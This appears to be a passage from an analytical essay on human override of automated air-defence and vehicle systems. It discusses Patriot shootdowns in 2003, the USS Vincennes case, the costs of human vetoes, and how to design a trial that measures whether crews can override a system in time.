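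The switch has to act while the backup can still recover the situation. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed *v*, with a total delay *t* for sensing and switching and a braking deceleration *a*, the latest safe distance is

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

If a vehicle is moving at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, an automatic backup with a 0.3-second delay needs 13 metres to stop it, 3 during the delay and 10 while braking. A person who took two seconds to react would need 30 metres. The automatic backup can therefore wait longer before it intervenes and, as on the F-16, interferes less.

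A ground vehicle can usually stop safely, but an air defence battery has no equally safe option. Holding fire protects a friendly jet but exposes the battery to a real missile. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force forbade all Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came after that order, but Hawley notes that they often arrive too quickly for such approval to be practical.

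A more selective fallback could prevent a launcher from firing automatically at a track that only one sensor has seen while friendly aircraft are nearby. Patriot operators can also abort a missile after launch, so the system could abort automatically if a friendly identification signal arrived late. This would add the interceptor's flight time to the time available without delaying the launch. An automatic abort might have saved the pilot in the F/A-18 case, if the Army board was right that the evidence to abort existed.

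A backup needs its own source of information, because a false track caused by radar interference would cause the same error in any backup that used the same radar. A backup also adds new ways to fail. An enemy who learned to imitate a friendly signal could make interceptors abort, and a launcher that required two sensors would be useless once the enemy jammed one. Testers therefore have to inject faults into the backup and the switch as well as the main system, and count both the times they fail to act and the times they act needlessly.

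### People also override correct advice

A crew that can override a system can do so even when the system is right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had recognised the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under great pressure, trusted their own mistaken judgement.

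That account is somewhat too favourable to the machine. The Navy's investigation found that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a code that civilian aircraft use, while crew members reported that it was descending and associated it with a military code. The system gave the crew correct data but did not clearly identify the aircraft as an airliner. Even so, the case is strong evidence that human judgement can cause the failure, and that a faster override would have made no difference.

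Suppose a crew receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 970 are right and 30 are wrong, and it rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. Its vetoes prevent 18 mistakes and block 48 or 49 correct actions, so the veto is worth having only if acting on a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That is almost certainly true for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be for an incoming missile. Vetoing all 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 would have saved two aircraft and let nine missiles through.

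Hawley makes the related point that operators who supervise the system too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit human vetoes in some engagements, but not to remove them everywhere. It also points to a flaw in tests that use only wrong advice, since an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Timing the override in a trial

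A trial could determine whether a particular crew can override a particular pipeline in time. The crew would work full shifts in a simulator whose recommendations were nearly always right, except for an error planted at an unannounced hour. Testers would record when the fault began, when the alarm sounded, when the operator began investigating and identified the problem, and when the order went out and took effect. A copy of the simulation would continue without the intervention to show when the first irreversible consequence would have occurred.

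An override would count as a success only if it was correct and made in time. Testers would score the crew's responses to correct recommendations the same way, including recommendations that were unusual and looked wrong. They would compare quiet shifts with busy ones, the first hour with the eighth, and recommendations shown alone with those shown alongside the contradictory evidence. Some runs would use the automatic fallback instead of the crew, and some would use both, since the two may interfere with each other.

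Such a trial is expensive because the planted errors must surprise the crew. After meeting one, a crew will look for the next, so each crew provides only one or two realistic measurements. To support a claim that overrides succeed at least 95 percent of the time, testers would need about 59 independent successes without a failure, and therefore about 59 crews, or roughly one from each Patriot battery deployed in 2003. They could plant later errors weeks apart in routine training, which would cost less but take longer.

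If crews met the standard even on busy shifts, a force could reasonably count human approval as a safeguard for that task. If they met it only on quiet shifts, the force would have to limit how many recommendations each officer received. If detection took up most of the time, better sensors would help more than better training, but training would help more if crews were slow to understand what they saw. If even the fastest crew could not override the system in the time available, the force would have to either use an automatic fallback that had passed the same trial or keep the system out of that role.
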